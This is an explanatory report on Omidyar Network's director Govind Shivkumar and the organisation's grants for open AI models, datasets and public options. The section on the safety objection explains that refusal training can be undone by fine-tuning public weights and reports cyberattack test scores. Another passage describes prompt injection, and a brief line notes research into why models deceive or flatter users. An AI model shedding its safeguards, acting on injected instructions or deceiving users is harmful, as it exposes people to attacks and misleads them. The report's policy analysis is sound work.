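# Govind Shivkumar and Omidyar Network's funding of open AI models

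## Shivkumar's role and his earlier case for open-source software

Govind Shivkumar is a director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation set up in 2004 by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar. He manages its grants for open-source software, data governance and AI projects meant to serve the public, and oversees its for-profit investments in late-stage AI companies. Omidyar Network funds AI that anyone can download and study, but it also owns shares in Anthropic, which keeps its models' inner workings private. Shivkumar came to AI from open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on. He had already argued in that field that philanthropies should pay for shared technology, and much of the case for funding open AI depends on how far that argument applies to AI.

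### Career and present duties

Shivkumar qualified as a chartered accountant and began his career at Citigroup. He later worked at Unitus Capital, which raises money for businesses with social aims, and spent about ten years at LGT, a private banking and asset management group. He is a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. According to its profile of him, *Govind Shivkumar*, he has made over 20 investments and seven exits (sales of a holding).

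At Omidyar Network, Shivkumar set up the practice that funds open-source software. Its grantees include the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which arranges security reviews of widely used code. He also helped found the Open Source Policy Network at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and MOSIP, an open-source system for national digital identity. By Carnegie's count, 14 countries were putting MOSIP in place. It is an example of what development agencies call digital public infrastructure, the basic systems for identity, payments and data exchange that a whole society uses. The same portfolio also included technical standards, cybersecurity and internet governance.

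AI was a late addition to Shivkumar's listed areas of focus. OpenForum Europe's *Govind Shivkumar*, a speaker's biography from 2023, does not mention it, and Carnegie's undated profile puts generative AI at the end of the list, beside Web3. Omidyar Network's *Govind Shivkumar*, his current official biography, puts AI first. The recent "investments" it names include Anthropic, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the venture fund Skydeck and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Here "investments" covers grants as well as shares that may earn a return. The biography also credits him with a key role in setting up several pooled funds, including CoDevelop, for digital public infrastructure, and the FOSS Sustainability Fund, for free and open-source software.

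### How Omidyar Network gives and invests

Omidyar Network can do both because it consists of a 501(c)(3) foundation, the usual American form for a charity, and a limited liability company, according to its *Who We Are*. The foundation makes grants to nonprofits. The company can buy stakes in startups and fund nonprofits that are not public charities, such as social welfare organisations, which US law allows to lobby more freely. Anamitra Deb, a colleague of Shivkumar's, calls this a "dual checkbook" in Institute of Design's *Shaping an Inclusive AI Future with Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network*.

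Programme and policy staff lead most individual funding decisions, within priorities that the executive team approves for several years at a time. An investment committee that includes board members may also review an award, depending on its size and type. The average award in 2023 and 2024 was $205,000. Grantees keep full control of their policies and public statements, so a grantee's opinion on open AI is not evidence of Omidyar Network's opinion.

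Michele Jawando now runs Omidyar Network, which announced her appointment as chief executive on 11 March 2026 (Omidyar Network, 2026). She is a lawyer who worked in Congress and at Google before joining in 2021. Her predecessor, Mike Kubzansky, had held the post since 2018 and was leaving to build a new entity for steering AI investment towards the public good. The organisation bought the Anthropic shares in 2024, when Kubzansky was chief executive.

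### What Shivkumar has signed

Few public documents carry Shivkumar's name. *Growing demand for digital public infrastructure requires coordinated investment* (Shivkumar, 2021), which he wrote alone, is about government systems, not AI. During the pandemic, some countries could send cash to their citizens and distribute vaccines in good order while others struggled, and he attributed much of the difference to digital systems that already existed. He wanted coordinated international funding so that such systems would be ready before the next emergency. He also wanted ethical safeguards from the start, and called building systems with such reach without them "a fool's errand at best; at worst it's catastrophic". Much of the piece reports other people's work, including a Harvard white paper that Omidyar Network paid for, which includes advice that funders should hold themselves to account as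 well, for instance through ethics committees.

He also co-authored a 2022 essay on open-source software and, with many others, a 2024 paper from the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness in AI. In April 2023, Satapathy and Gaur published a 44-minute interview with him on *State of the Stack*, their podcast on digital public infrastructure. It covered open-source communities, their governance and their finances. The episode notes list another piece by him, published by the World Economic Forum in August 2021, on bringing digital inclusion to the people who need it most. No solo article or recorded talk by Shivkumar on AI appears to be public. Omidyar Network's *Our Vision for a Responsible Tech Future* (2025) and *Generative AI* set out the organisation's position rather than his personal views.

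### The 2022 essay on open infrastructure

In June 2022, Shivkumar and Alex Krasodomski-Jones made the case for funding open-source software in *It's in Everyone's Interest to Sustain our Open Digital Future*. The Living Library, an online collection of writing on governance, credits them in its reprinted extract, but Omidyar Network's own copy (2022) shows no author. The essay promotes *The Open Road* (Krasodomski-Jones, Judson and colleagues, 2022), a longer study that the British think tank Demos produced with Omidyar Network and addressed partly to philanthropies. Krasodomski-Jones was its lead author. Omidyar Network thus backed a report that urged funders to spend more in a field it was already funding. The report is therefore not an outside endorsement of the argument, though that does not make the argument wrong.

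Shivkumar and Krasodomski-Jones begin with the benefits of openness. Hospitals, banks and messaging services all run on open-source code, which anyone can inspect and alter, so engineers can adapt it to their users' needs instead of starting from scratch. Open standards such as HTML, the common way of coding a web page, let products from different makers work together. They also quote an unnamed speaker on security: "More transparency means more scrutiny, which means fewer overlooked security vulnerabilities." Programmers have held a similar view for decades. Eric Raymond gave the best-known version in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, writing that given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. His book is first on the reading list Shivkumar gave for State of the Stack's *Open Source Communities in the DPI Ecosystem with Govind Shivkumar*.

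According to the essay, everyone relies on this code, but hardly anyone pays to maintain it. Volunteers do most of the work, and many are tired and short of money. Security flaws occasionally expose the neglect. Heartbleed, found in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. It let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Log4Shell, found in late 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record their activity. It let attackers run their own code on other people's machines.

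Both failures count against the simple version of the claim about scrutiny. The faulty OpenSSL code had been public for about two years before anyone reported the problem, and the faulty Log4j code for about eight. Openness allows people to inspect code but doesn't ensure that anyone will. The request for money is therefore central to the argument, because without paid maintainers and auditors, openness may do little to improve security in practice.

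GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, reports that a third of maintainers are unpaid, rather less than the phrase "largely" volunteers would suggest. But it also reports that a third of maintainers look after their project alone. That may be more worrying, because one person's illness or loss of interest can leave a widely used library with nobody in charge.

Shivkumar and Krasodomski-Jones reject the idea that Heartbleed is a reason to buy commercial software instead. "This is not an argument for closed proprietary systems," they write, arguing that such systems suffer attacks all the time too. This is a fair response to that case for closed software, but it doesn't show that open software is safer, and the essay doesn't compare how often each kind fails.

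Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues ask funders to help maintain open-source software by looking after developers, paying for code audits and supporting the nonprofit bodies that maintain standards. They also suggest studying whether governments could help through their purchasing rules and through software bills of materials, which list a program's components. They are cautious about money because some open-source communities lack the tools and governance to handle a grant, and they worry as much about states or companies capturing the projects. They end by warning that if the system fails, it will fail slowly, as development moves into private hands and licences become more restrictive.

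Some funders have since acted on this diagnosis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Digital Technology Fund to secure and sustain open source software* reports that Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, a public body, agreed to support the maintainers of Log4j. But in September 2025 the organisations that run public package registries, from which programmers download shared code, said in a joint statement that most of their systems still depend on goodwill, according to IT Brew's *Stewards of public open-source infrastructure say a better funding model is needed* (2025).

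### From open software to open models

Omidyar Network says its generative AI programme builds on earlier work that includes open-source ecosystems, and it promises support for "public options and open-source infrastructure". Defining the terms used for AI models helps show how well the earlier case for open-source software applies to them.

A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Developers built writing tools and programming assistants on OpenAI's GPT-3, for example. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine its output. Users of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, send requests to a service and never hold the weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code used to train it. Meta's Llama 3 is open-weight,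 but Meta did not release its training data. For a model to be open-source, the developer must release enough of the weights, the code and the information about the data, on free terms, for others to use, study, change and share the system. EleutherAI released its Pythia models with the training code and with tools for rebuilding the training data in its original order. People still dispute how much a developer must release for a model to count as open-source.

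The benefit of reuse carries over well to open-weight models. A hospital or university can train one a little further on its own material, much as an engineer adapts a library, without needing any permission beyond the licence. But the largest models can be expensive to use even when the weights are free, because they need racks of costly chips, while Log4j runs on any laptop.

The benefits of outside scrutiny carry over from open-source software to open AI models only in part. A programmer can find a faulty instruction by reading source code line by line, as eventually happened with OpenSSL, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. With open weights, outsiders can run the model as often as they like, examine its internal activity and try to work out how it reaches its answers. A closed service permits much less of this. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the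 technology industry, accepts the familiar complaints about open source, including its reliance on unpaid labour, but still finds that it lets far more people use and examine important technologies than closed models do. That seems right, though what people can examine in a model is its behaviour and partly deciphered mechanisms. A maintainer can often fix a software library by changing a few lines, whereas correcting a model usually means more training, with some risk of disrupting what already worked.

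The argument is weakest on cost. Volunteers can write and maintain a software library in their spare time, so a modest grant goes a long way, but they cannot train a leading model that way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. That is almost 490 awards of Omidyar Network's average size. Researchers are expensive too. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, EleutherAI's Biderman describes staff whose pay tripled or quadrupled when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired them away. Two organizations in Shivkumar's portfolio therefore compete for the same researchers, and one can pay several times as much as the other. EleutherAI studies how AI systems make decisions instead of competing to build ever-larger models. Grants the size of the earlier software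 grants can pay for that kind of work. They can also pay for the open-source programs that researchers use to train and test models, which need maintainers just as OpenSSL does.

The essay's argument that proprietary systems have vulnerabilities too also covers fewer of the concerns about AI. Shivkumar and Krasodomski-Jones were writing about attackers who break into software that other people depend on. Critics of open models worry as well about people who download a model and use it to cause harm, which the argument does not address. A company with a closed model can cut off such a user, but the publisher of open weights cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

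Their warning about private control, by contrast, may apply more strongly to AI than it did to software. Users of an open-source library can copy the code and keep developing it if the company behind it abandons the project. If a company stops releasing open-weight models, users can keep and adjust the last version, but to produce a successor they would also need the training code, the data or a good description of it, and a great deal of computing power.

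## The Columbia Convening and its framework for openness

On 29 February 2024, Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics gathered over 40 people to discuss what "open" should mean for AI. Software usually counts as open if its source code is public under a free licence, but a developer can publish an AI model's code, data or weights without the others, so that test can't settle whether a model is open.

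The hosts had already publicly supported openness by coordinating a letter in October 2023, before Britain's AI safety summit. Its more than 1,800 signatories called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. The guest list in Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) includes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and people from IBM, GitHub, the AI Now Institute and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google attended. According to Mozilla, the participants still differed widely on how far openness should go and why it mattered.

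Shivkumar attended as Omidyar Network's "Director, Investments". Martin Tisné came from The Omidyar Group, the wider family of organisations the Omidyars founded. EleutherAI sent two people.

Mozilla Foundation paid for at least part of the convening, giving Columbia $50,000 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, a profile based on tax filings. The resulting paper and Mozilla's announcement of the meeting do not list Omidyar Network as a funder. Grantable's *Omidyar Network Fund Inc* does not show a grant for the event either, but it itemises only a few of the 242 grants that Omidyar Network's foundation made in 2024. Direct funding therefore looks unlikely but cannot be ruled out. Omidyar Network may have helped indirectly through Mozilla Foundation, which received seven grants totalling $1,907,000 from Omidyar Network's foundation between 2020 and 2023, according to Grantable's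 separate profile of Mozilla Foundation's donors.

Sixteen of the participants, including Shivkumar, published a joint paper in May 2024. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) offers a common way to describe how open an AI system is. Besides LeCun, the signatories included Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who studies the risks of open models, and Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The signatories do not say who wrote which part, so the paper is evidence of what Shivkumar was willing to sign, but not of his own opinion on each point.

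### The parts that a developer can open

Basdevant and colleagues divide the AI stack into parts that a developer can open separately. The bottom layer is infrastructure such as chips and cloud services. The middle layer is the model, which consists of data, code and weights, and the top layer is the product that people use. Documentation, licences and safeguards can apply to every layer.

Opening the data lets outsiders see what the model was trained on. For most language models, that is mainly a huge snapshot of the web. Researchers were able to examine one such collection, Common Crawl, and documented hate speech and low-quality text in it. Developers also train models on smaller collections, such as records of which answers people preferred. Access to these lets outsiders see how a developer shaped the model's behaviour and what it trained the model to refuse. Publishing the test questions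 lets others check the developer's scores and notice what the tests leave out. The exact wording matters because even spacing and punctuation can change a model's score.

Open code lets people repeat the developer's work. They can check how the developer filtered the data, retrain the model on other material, or study which training methods make a model more likely to memorise its training data. Shared code for running models has also made them cheaper to use, which helps people who don't train models.

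When a developer publishes a model's final weights, people can run the model privately and adapt it to their own language or profession. The developer can also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, so that researchers can follow how the model's abilities develop. Some developers also release reward models, which score answers by how well they match people's preferences. Other developers can use these to train safer models without collecting the preferences again.

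Openness does least to widen access to computing power. Basdevant and colleagues accept that influence may remain concentrated in well-funded laboratories even when model weights are open, because chips are expensive.

Documentation includes where the data came from, what the developer intended the model for and how much computing power it used. Licences set out what people may legally do with each part, but Basdevant and colleagues cite research in which over 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified". A developer can also publish a model's safeguards, which are the filters, rules and safety training that restrict its output, so that others can test and improve them.

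### Degrees of openness

Basdevant and colleagues describe degrees of openness but deliberately set no minimum, partly because people want openness for different reasons. A startup that wants to avoid depending on one supplier may need only the weights and a permissive licence, while someone checking a model for bias will want the data. According to Mozilla's *Technical Readout*, some participants defined openness as the broad public availability of a system's key artifacts and documentation. But people with different aims will disagree about which artifacts are key.

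Earlier researchers had also measured openness in incompatible ways. Irene Solaiman's scale has six levels, from fully closed to fully open. A group at Radboud University scores models on 13 criteria, while the Open Source Initiative treats a system as either open source or not. EleutherAI criticised scoring because it can make transparency look like a goal in itself, when the purpose is to hold developers to account.

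There may also have been a diplomatic reason. In 2023 the Open Source Initiative said that Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model was not open source. Maffulli and LeCun could both sign a description of the options, but they would probably have struggled to agree on a threshold for openness.

A funder can use the framework as a checklist of things to ask a developer about, but not to decide whether a release is open enough to deserve a grant. Other groups have set thresholds for openness. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, for example, sorts releases into three classes, and the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition later in 2024.

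The framework can help compare model releases. A company might publish only a model's final weights and a licence, whereas the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, released much more with its OLMo language models in February 2024.

| Part | Weights-only release | OLMo | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Withheld | Published in full | Look for bias and trace what the model learned from |
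| Training code | Withheld | Published | Repeat the training or change it |
| Final weights | Published | Published | Run, adapt and examine the model |
| Checkpoints | Withheld | More than 500 published | Follow how the model changed during training |
| Evaluation code | Withheld | Published | Repeat the developer's tests |
| Training logs | Withheld | Published | See how the training went |

A hospital could adapt either release to its own records. If the model did very well on a medical exam, the hospital could search OLMo's training data to check whether it contained the exam questions, but for the other model it would have to rely on what the developer said.

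### What the readout asked of governments

In *Policy Readout*, Tiwari (2024) turned the discussion into requests to governments. Tiwari asked them to help open developers directly by funding open AI research with clear social benefits, adapting intellectual property law to open licensing, and widening access to computing power through supercomputing centres and partnerships with companies. Tiwari also warned that this spending should not entrench the largest cloud providers, and called for governments to update competition law for the AI market.

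Other requests would apply to closed developers too. Tiwari wanted governments to encourage disclosure of training data and safety audits, and to legally require risk assessments for certain uses of AI. Independent audits could begin as voluntary standards and later become binding. New liability rules would separate developers' responsibilities from deployers'.

Tiwari also asked governments to include standard definitions of openness in their AI standards, with the open-source community leading the drafting. The framework, published two months later, contained no such definition. Tiwari lists misuse of the weights among the drawbacks of openness, but none of the requests covers when a developer should keep weights private, which is the main question for critics of open models.

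### The safety objection

The first argument against publishing the weights of powerful models is that nobody can recall them, so a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo this with a little more training. For this reason, Basdevant and colleagues report that current safety training is "worthless" once the weights are public. Separate filters are even easier to avoid, since whoever runs the model can leave them out.

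Neither fact would matter much if the models could not do serious harm, so the objection also depends on their capabilities continuing to grow. Their ability to carry out cyberattacks has grown quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, while the best open-weight model of the month before scored 24%. In one of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would often be harder to attack. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from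 trying, so the testers did not need to remove them.

If these trends continue, some developer will eventually publish a model that gives many people a dangerous ability, and nobody will be able to recall the model.

Basdevant and colleagues reply in part that safety depends on the whole system and its setting, so it is a mistake to judge the model alone. This is a good answer for accidental harm, since a hospital that deploys an open model can add its own filters and keep a doctor in charge. It is much weaker against an attacker, who also builds the system around the model and has no reason to make it safe.

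### Marginal risk and the evidence from 2026

A better reply rests on marginal risk, the extra danger from releasing a model openly compared with closed models and tools that already exist. If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the weights prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of openness. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for judging this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which the framework paper summarises. An assessor specifies the threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and what defences exist. The assessor then shows how much the published weights add to the threat and how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence lacking for many of the alleged dangers.

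The evidence on cyberattacks is now much better, and at first sight it seems to favour open models. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the most capable closed American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the network attack, while Kimi K3 completed 17. In the browser test, the closed models managed to run any code they liked on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

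However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Ordinary customers cannot do that, and the company can close the account of anyone who tries to get around the safeguards. Measuring marginal risk would require comparing Kimi K3 with what a closed model will do for a hostile customer. The tests did not make that comparison, so they probably understate how much risk an open release adds.

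Closed models also have a short lead. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. That leaves defenders less time to use closed models to find and repair flaws before open models catch up.

Moonshot applied something like marginal-risk reasoning to its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 amid growing fears of AI-driven hacking (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained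 with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%. Removing the material therefore moved Kimi from above DeepSeek's model to below it, so by this measure the release added little to what attackers could already download.

A model trained to refuse still has the skill, and a user can unlock it. If removing the material keeps the model from learning the skill, the user has to teach it, which should take more work. But the released Kimi kept about 90% of the uncut version's score, perhaps because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. A determined user could also recover some of the rest by training the model on hacking material.

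The comparison with DeepSeek also shows a weakness in the marginal-risk argument. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk beyond the latest open model, but after several such releases, the models that anyone can download may be far more dangerous than at the start. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems a modest addition beside V4.1-Flash, but Kimi K3, released three months earlier, had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks. An assessor would also need a fixed baseline, such as the open models of a year before, to notice the cumulative increase.

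The safety objection to publishing weights is therefore serious for the most capable models, at least where cyberattacks are concerned, but much weaker for the kind of model a philanthropy can afford to support. EleutherAI's largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, or individual weights, while Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion.

### The second convening

Mozilla and Columbia held a second convening, on openness and safety, in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. The French government's AI Action Summit co-sponsored it. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* does not list Shivkumar as a participant, and he is not an author of the proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). The proceedings acknowledge funding from Mozilla and Columbia and do not mention Omidyar Network as a funder.

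The second group spent less time on what "open" means and more on how people who build products with open models can make them safe. They catalogued the available filters and other safety tools and found that few safety tests covered images, sound or languages other than English. Defences were also limited against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI system that reads it. François and colleagues also took up the comparison with software security, quoting officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who held that open security tools help defenders more than they help attackers, many of whom would get them anyway.

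Better filters and tests help small developers who want a safe product and often can't afford to build their own, but do little to stop deliberate misuse.

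## Grants for open models, open data and public alternatives

Omidyar Network set out its plans for AI in a 2023 position paper, *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Tech Future*. It wanted many kinds of people to help shape the technology, AI to make workers more capable instead of replacing them, and regulation to keep pace with innovation. It also argued that a few companies, governments or rich people should not hold all the power over AI. Its commitments included better audits and support for open-source infrastructure and public options, which are AI models or computing services provided by or for the public as an alternative to commercial ones.

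### A small part of $30 million

On 5 December 2023, Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for generative AI. It aimed to bring more perspectives into AI development, promote competition and help workers share in the gains. It mentioned open models only briefly, as part of promoting competition. Some grantees would "explore open-source and public option models", while others would build audit tools, do research or run campaigns. Under the same aim, Omidyar Network planned to invest in venture capital funds whose companies used AI for medical diagnosis, chip design and car batteries, so the $30 million was probably not all grants.

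Focus groups helped Omidyar Network choose its priorities. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a news report on the announcement, the groups wanted to put immediate harms such as racial bias and deepfakes ahead of threats to human survival. A spokesperson also told Axios that the organisation was worried about highly concentrated AI markets. Funding open models is a reasonable response to that concern, but it does little about deepfakes, which people can make with open models too.

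The announcement did not give amounts for individual grantees. Some amounts appear in *Return of Private Foundation*, the tax filing for 2024 from Omidyar Network's foundation, and in Omidyar Network's list of awards. The first five grants below concern open or public AI, and the last three are other AI grants included for comparison.

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Project Action | $400,000 | Proposals for governing AI, including public options |
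| EleutherAI | $250,000 | General running costs |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $250,000 | Open Forum for AI |
| New York University | $99,964 | Pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and data |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | $48,200 | Research on open source and national security |
| Partnership on AI | $405,859 | Responsible technology |
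| Distributed AI Research Institute | $300,000 | General support |
| AFL-CIO Technology Institute | $250,000 | Workers' interests in AI |

Grants for open AI were a minor part of Omidyar Network's giving in 2024. EleutherAI, the two universities and the Center for Strategic and International Studies together received $648,164, or 1.7% of the $38.1 million the foundation paid out that year. The true share may be higher, because the filing leaves out payments by Omidyar Network's limited liability company, and some grantees with broader aims also work on openness.

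The filing also lists $45,000 for research at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs, which houses the institute that co-hosted the Columbia Convening. The filing does not describe the research, so the grant is some evidence of direct support for the convening, but not proof.

### What EleutherAI does

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. Biderman, who now leads it, objected to OpenAI's secrecy because she did not want a model's developer to control who could study it. In early 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the world's largest open-source language model. The group became a nonprofit in 2023.

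EleutherAI now has 15 full-time and part-time staff. They build training datasets, families of research models such as Pythia, and software for training and testing models. They also study how models learn and why they sometimes deceive or flatter users. Some staff are trying to develop safeguards that survive further training by anyone who has the weights, which would address part of the safety objection to open models.

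EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Biderman had turned down an investor who offered to raise $100 million if the laboratory gave up its nonprofit status. Omidyar Network approved its $250,000 grant to EleutherAI, equal to at least a twelfth of that annual budget, a week after announcing the $30 million. It apparently paid the grant in two equal installments in 2024.

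Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommended far more, $2,642,273 over four years, but for one researcher, Nora Belrose, and her team to study the inner workings of models. EleutherAI could spend Omidyar Network's grant on whatever it needed, which is useful to a small laboratory but makes the grant's results harder to trace.

### The Dataset Convening

EleutherAI's first big dataset, the Pile, became a standard resource for AI research after its release in 2020. But it included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and pressure from copyright holders forced it offline, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025). Companies facing copyright lawsuits have disclosed less about their training data.

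On 11 June 2024, Mozilla and EleutherAI brought together 30 people to discuss how to build datasets that anyone could lawfully share. They modelled this Dataset Convening on the Columbia Convening. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of openness. A dataset is replicable if its builders disclose enough for someone else to make a close copy, and open-access if anyone can download it. It is openly licensed only if anyone may use, change and share everything in it for any purpose.

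Many datasets that people call open are not openly licensed. For example, the Allen Institute for AI put an open licence on Dolma, the dataset it published with its OLMo models, but that licence does not cover the documents inside, whose authors keep their copyright.

The participants agreed on seven principles. Open datasets should make the market for language models more competitive, allow others to reproduce the work, limit harm while respecting people's wishes about their data, and include more languages and cultures. Their builders should give something back to the people who supply the data, cooperate with groups such as libraries and Wikipedia, and preserve the data for the long term.

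Some of these principles conflict. If a dataset's builder removes a text at its author's request, later researchers can't train on exactly the same data. EleutherAI prioritized reproducibility and planned to leave its next dataset unchanged after publication, while Pleias, a French company, wanted volunteers to keep revising its rival Common Corpus. Baack and colleagues recommend giving people a way to have their data removed, but accept that this can make research harder to reproduce.

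Lawful data is also expensive to collect. EleutherAI believed that about 500,000 American books had lost their copyright because nobody renewed it. To identify them, its staff had to match incomplete library and copyright records, and they did not know how many of the books had been scanned. Baack and colleagues want public money for such work, and legal protection for builders who correct licensing mistakes promptly.

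### The Common Pile

EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile in June 2025. It contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Computer code makes up over half of the text.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. That rule excludes licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. They also tried to avoid "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a false open licence. A licence notice on a web page might cover only one photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest websites in their collection by hand.

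Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that authors who chose an open licence did not necessarily agree to AI training specifically. Many chose their licences before language models were widely used. Some licences also require credit, which is easy to give when sharing the dataset but much harder when a model answers a question, because nobody can reliably trace the answer to the texts that influenced it.

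Kandpal and colleagues tested the data by training small models of the same design on different datasets, using 28 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from each. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed datasets in every test. The model trained on FineWeb, which draws on the web regardless of licence, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model beat the FineWeb model on academic knowledge but did worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

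They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests and was especially good at programming. But those models dated from 2023 and 2024, and Alibaba's newer Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher on most tests. The published results do not support the claim in Open Future's review that Comma matched or beat Qwen3.

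Qwen3's lead does not prove that open data is worse, because Qwen3 had far more training, but it does point to a shortage of open data. Kandpal and colleagues had to use some sources up to 16 times to train the second Comma model on 2 trillion tokens. EleutherAI's own account of the project, *The Common Pile v0.1*, attributes FineWeb's advantage to the larger pool of text from which its builders could select the best. The Comma models show that developers can train a competent language model without unlicensed text, but it is still uncertain whether they could train a leading one that way.

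Kandpal and colleagues do not name Omidyar Network among the dataset's funders. They credit Mozilla Foundation, the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and public research bodies in Canada and the United States. But they assembled the data in late 2024, and EleutherAI received Omidyar Network's money for general running costs that year. The grant therefore probably helped keep the laboratory going while its staff worked on the dataset, though it did not pay for the dataset specifically.

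### The Open Forum for AI

Carnegie Mellon University launched the Open Forum for AI in July 2024 to promote AI that extends human abilities and serves the public interest. Omidyar Network, the NobleReach Foundation and the university provided the first funding. The forum planned to do research, build prototypes, advise policymakers, bring in people with little say in AI and train others for public service.

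Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Launches New Initiative for Human-Centered AI* includes a statement by Jawando, then a senior vice president at Omidyar Network. She said open-source AI encourages innovation by lowering barriers, increasing competition and making the field more inclusive. But she recognised "challenges" and wanted the field to move towards "responsible open source AI".

Jawando did not explain what "responsible" would require. It could mean testing a model before publishing its weights, keeping the most dangerous models closed, or using a licence that forbids harmful uses. Such a licence would conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. The initiative was a partner in the forum, so the partners may not all have agreed on what they were promoting.

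Sayeed Choudhury, the forum's director, had recently become Omidyar Network's senior adviser on open source and also sat on the Open Source Initiative's board. The Atlantic Council's open-source policy network, which Shivkumar helped found, was another partner. Such overlaps are common in a small field, but because Choudhury had roles at both the forum and Omidyar Network, the forum's support for open AI is not independent evidence for Omidyar Network's view.

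The forum's first major product was to be an "Openness in AI framework" that divided openness into its components. The Columbia group had published a similar framework two months earlier, so the forum would have needed to add something new, such as a way to decide which components matter most for safety. Carnegie Mellon University's programme description also lists plans for position papers, policy recommendations and prototypes in 2024. It does not report results, so it is unclear how much the forum has delivered.

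The forum had taken President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as a guide for its policy work, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, six months after the forum's launch.

### Later pledges and pooled money

Omidyar Network also made three pledges to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open software, data and AI models for development. The alliance's undated entry, *Omidyar Network*, lists all three as "Planning".

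The first pledge was to support open training datasets by funding organisations such as EleutherAI, helping to develop licences and rules for sharing data, and coordinating donors. Omidyar Network has done at least some of this. Besides EleutherAI's grant, its 2024 payments included $87,500 to Connected by Data and $165,000 to the Datasphere Initiative, both for better ways of managing or sharing data. These grants may have come before the pledge, so they do not prove that it led to new spending.

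The other two pledges concerned advocacy. Omidyar Network said it would press for public investment in AI to favour open models and training data, help shape an international fund for public AI, and support the alliance's work in forums such as the one at Carnegie Mellon. The entry reports no results for these pledges either.

A much larger source of money is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation. Its members plan to spend $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. Some of the grants come from a pooled fund, which announced its first awards in May 2026.

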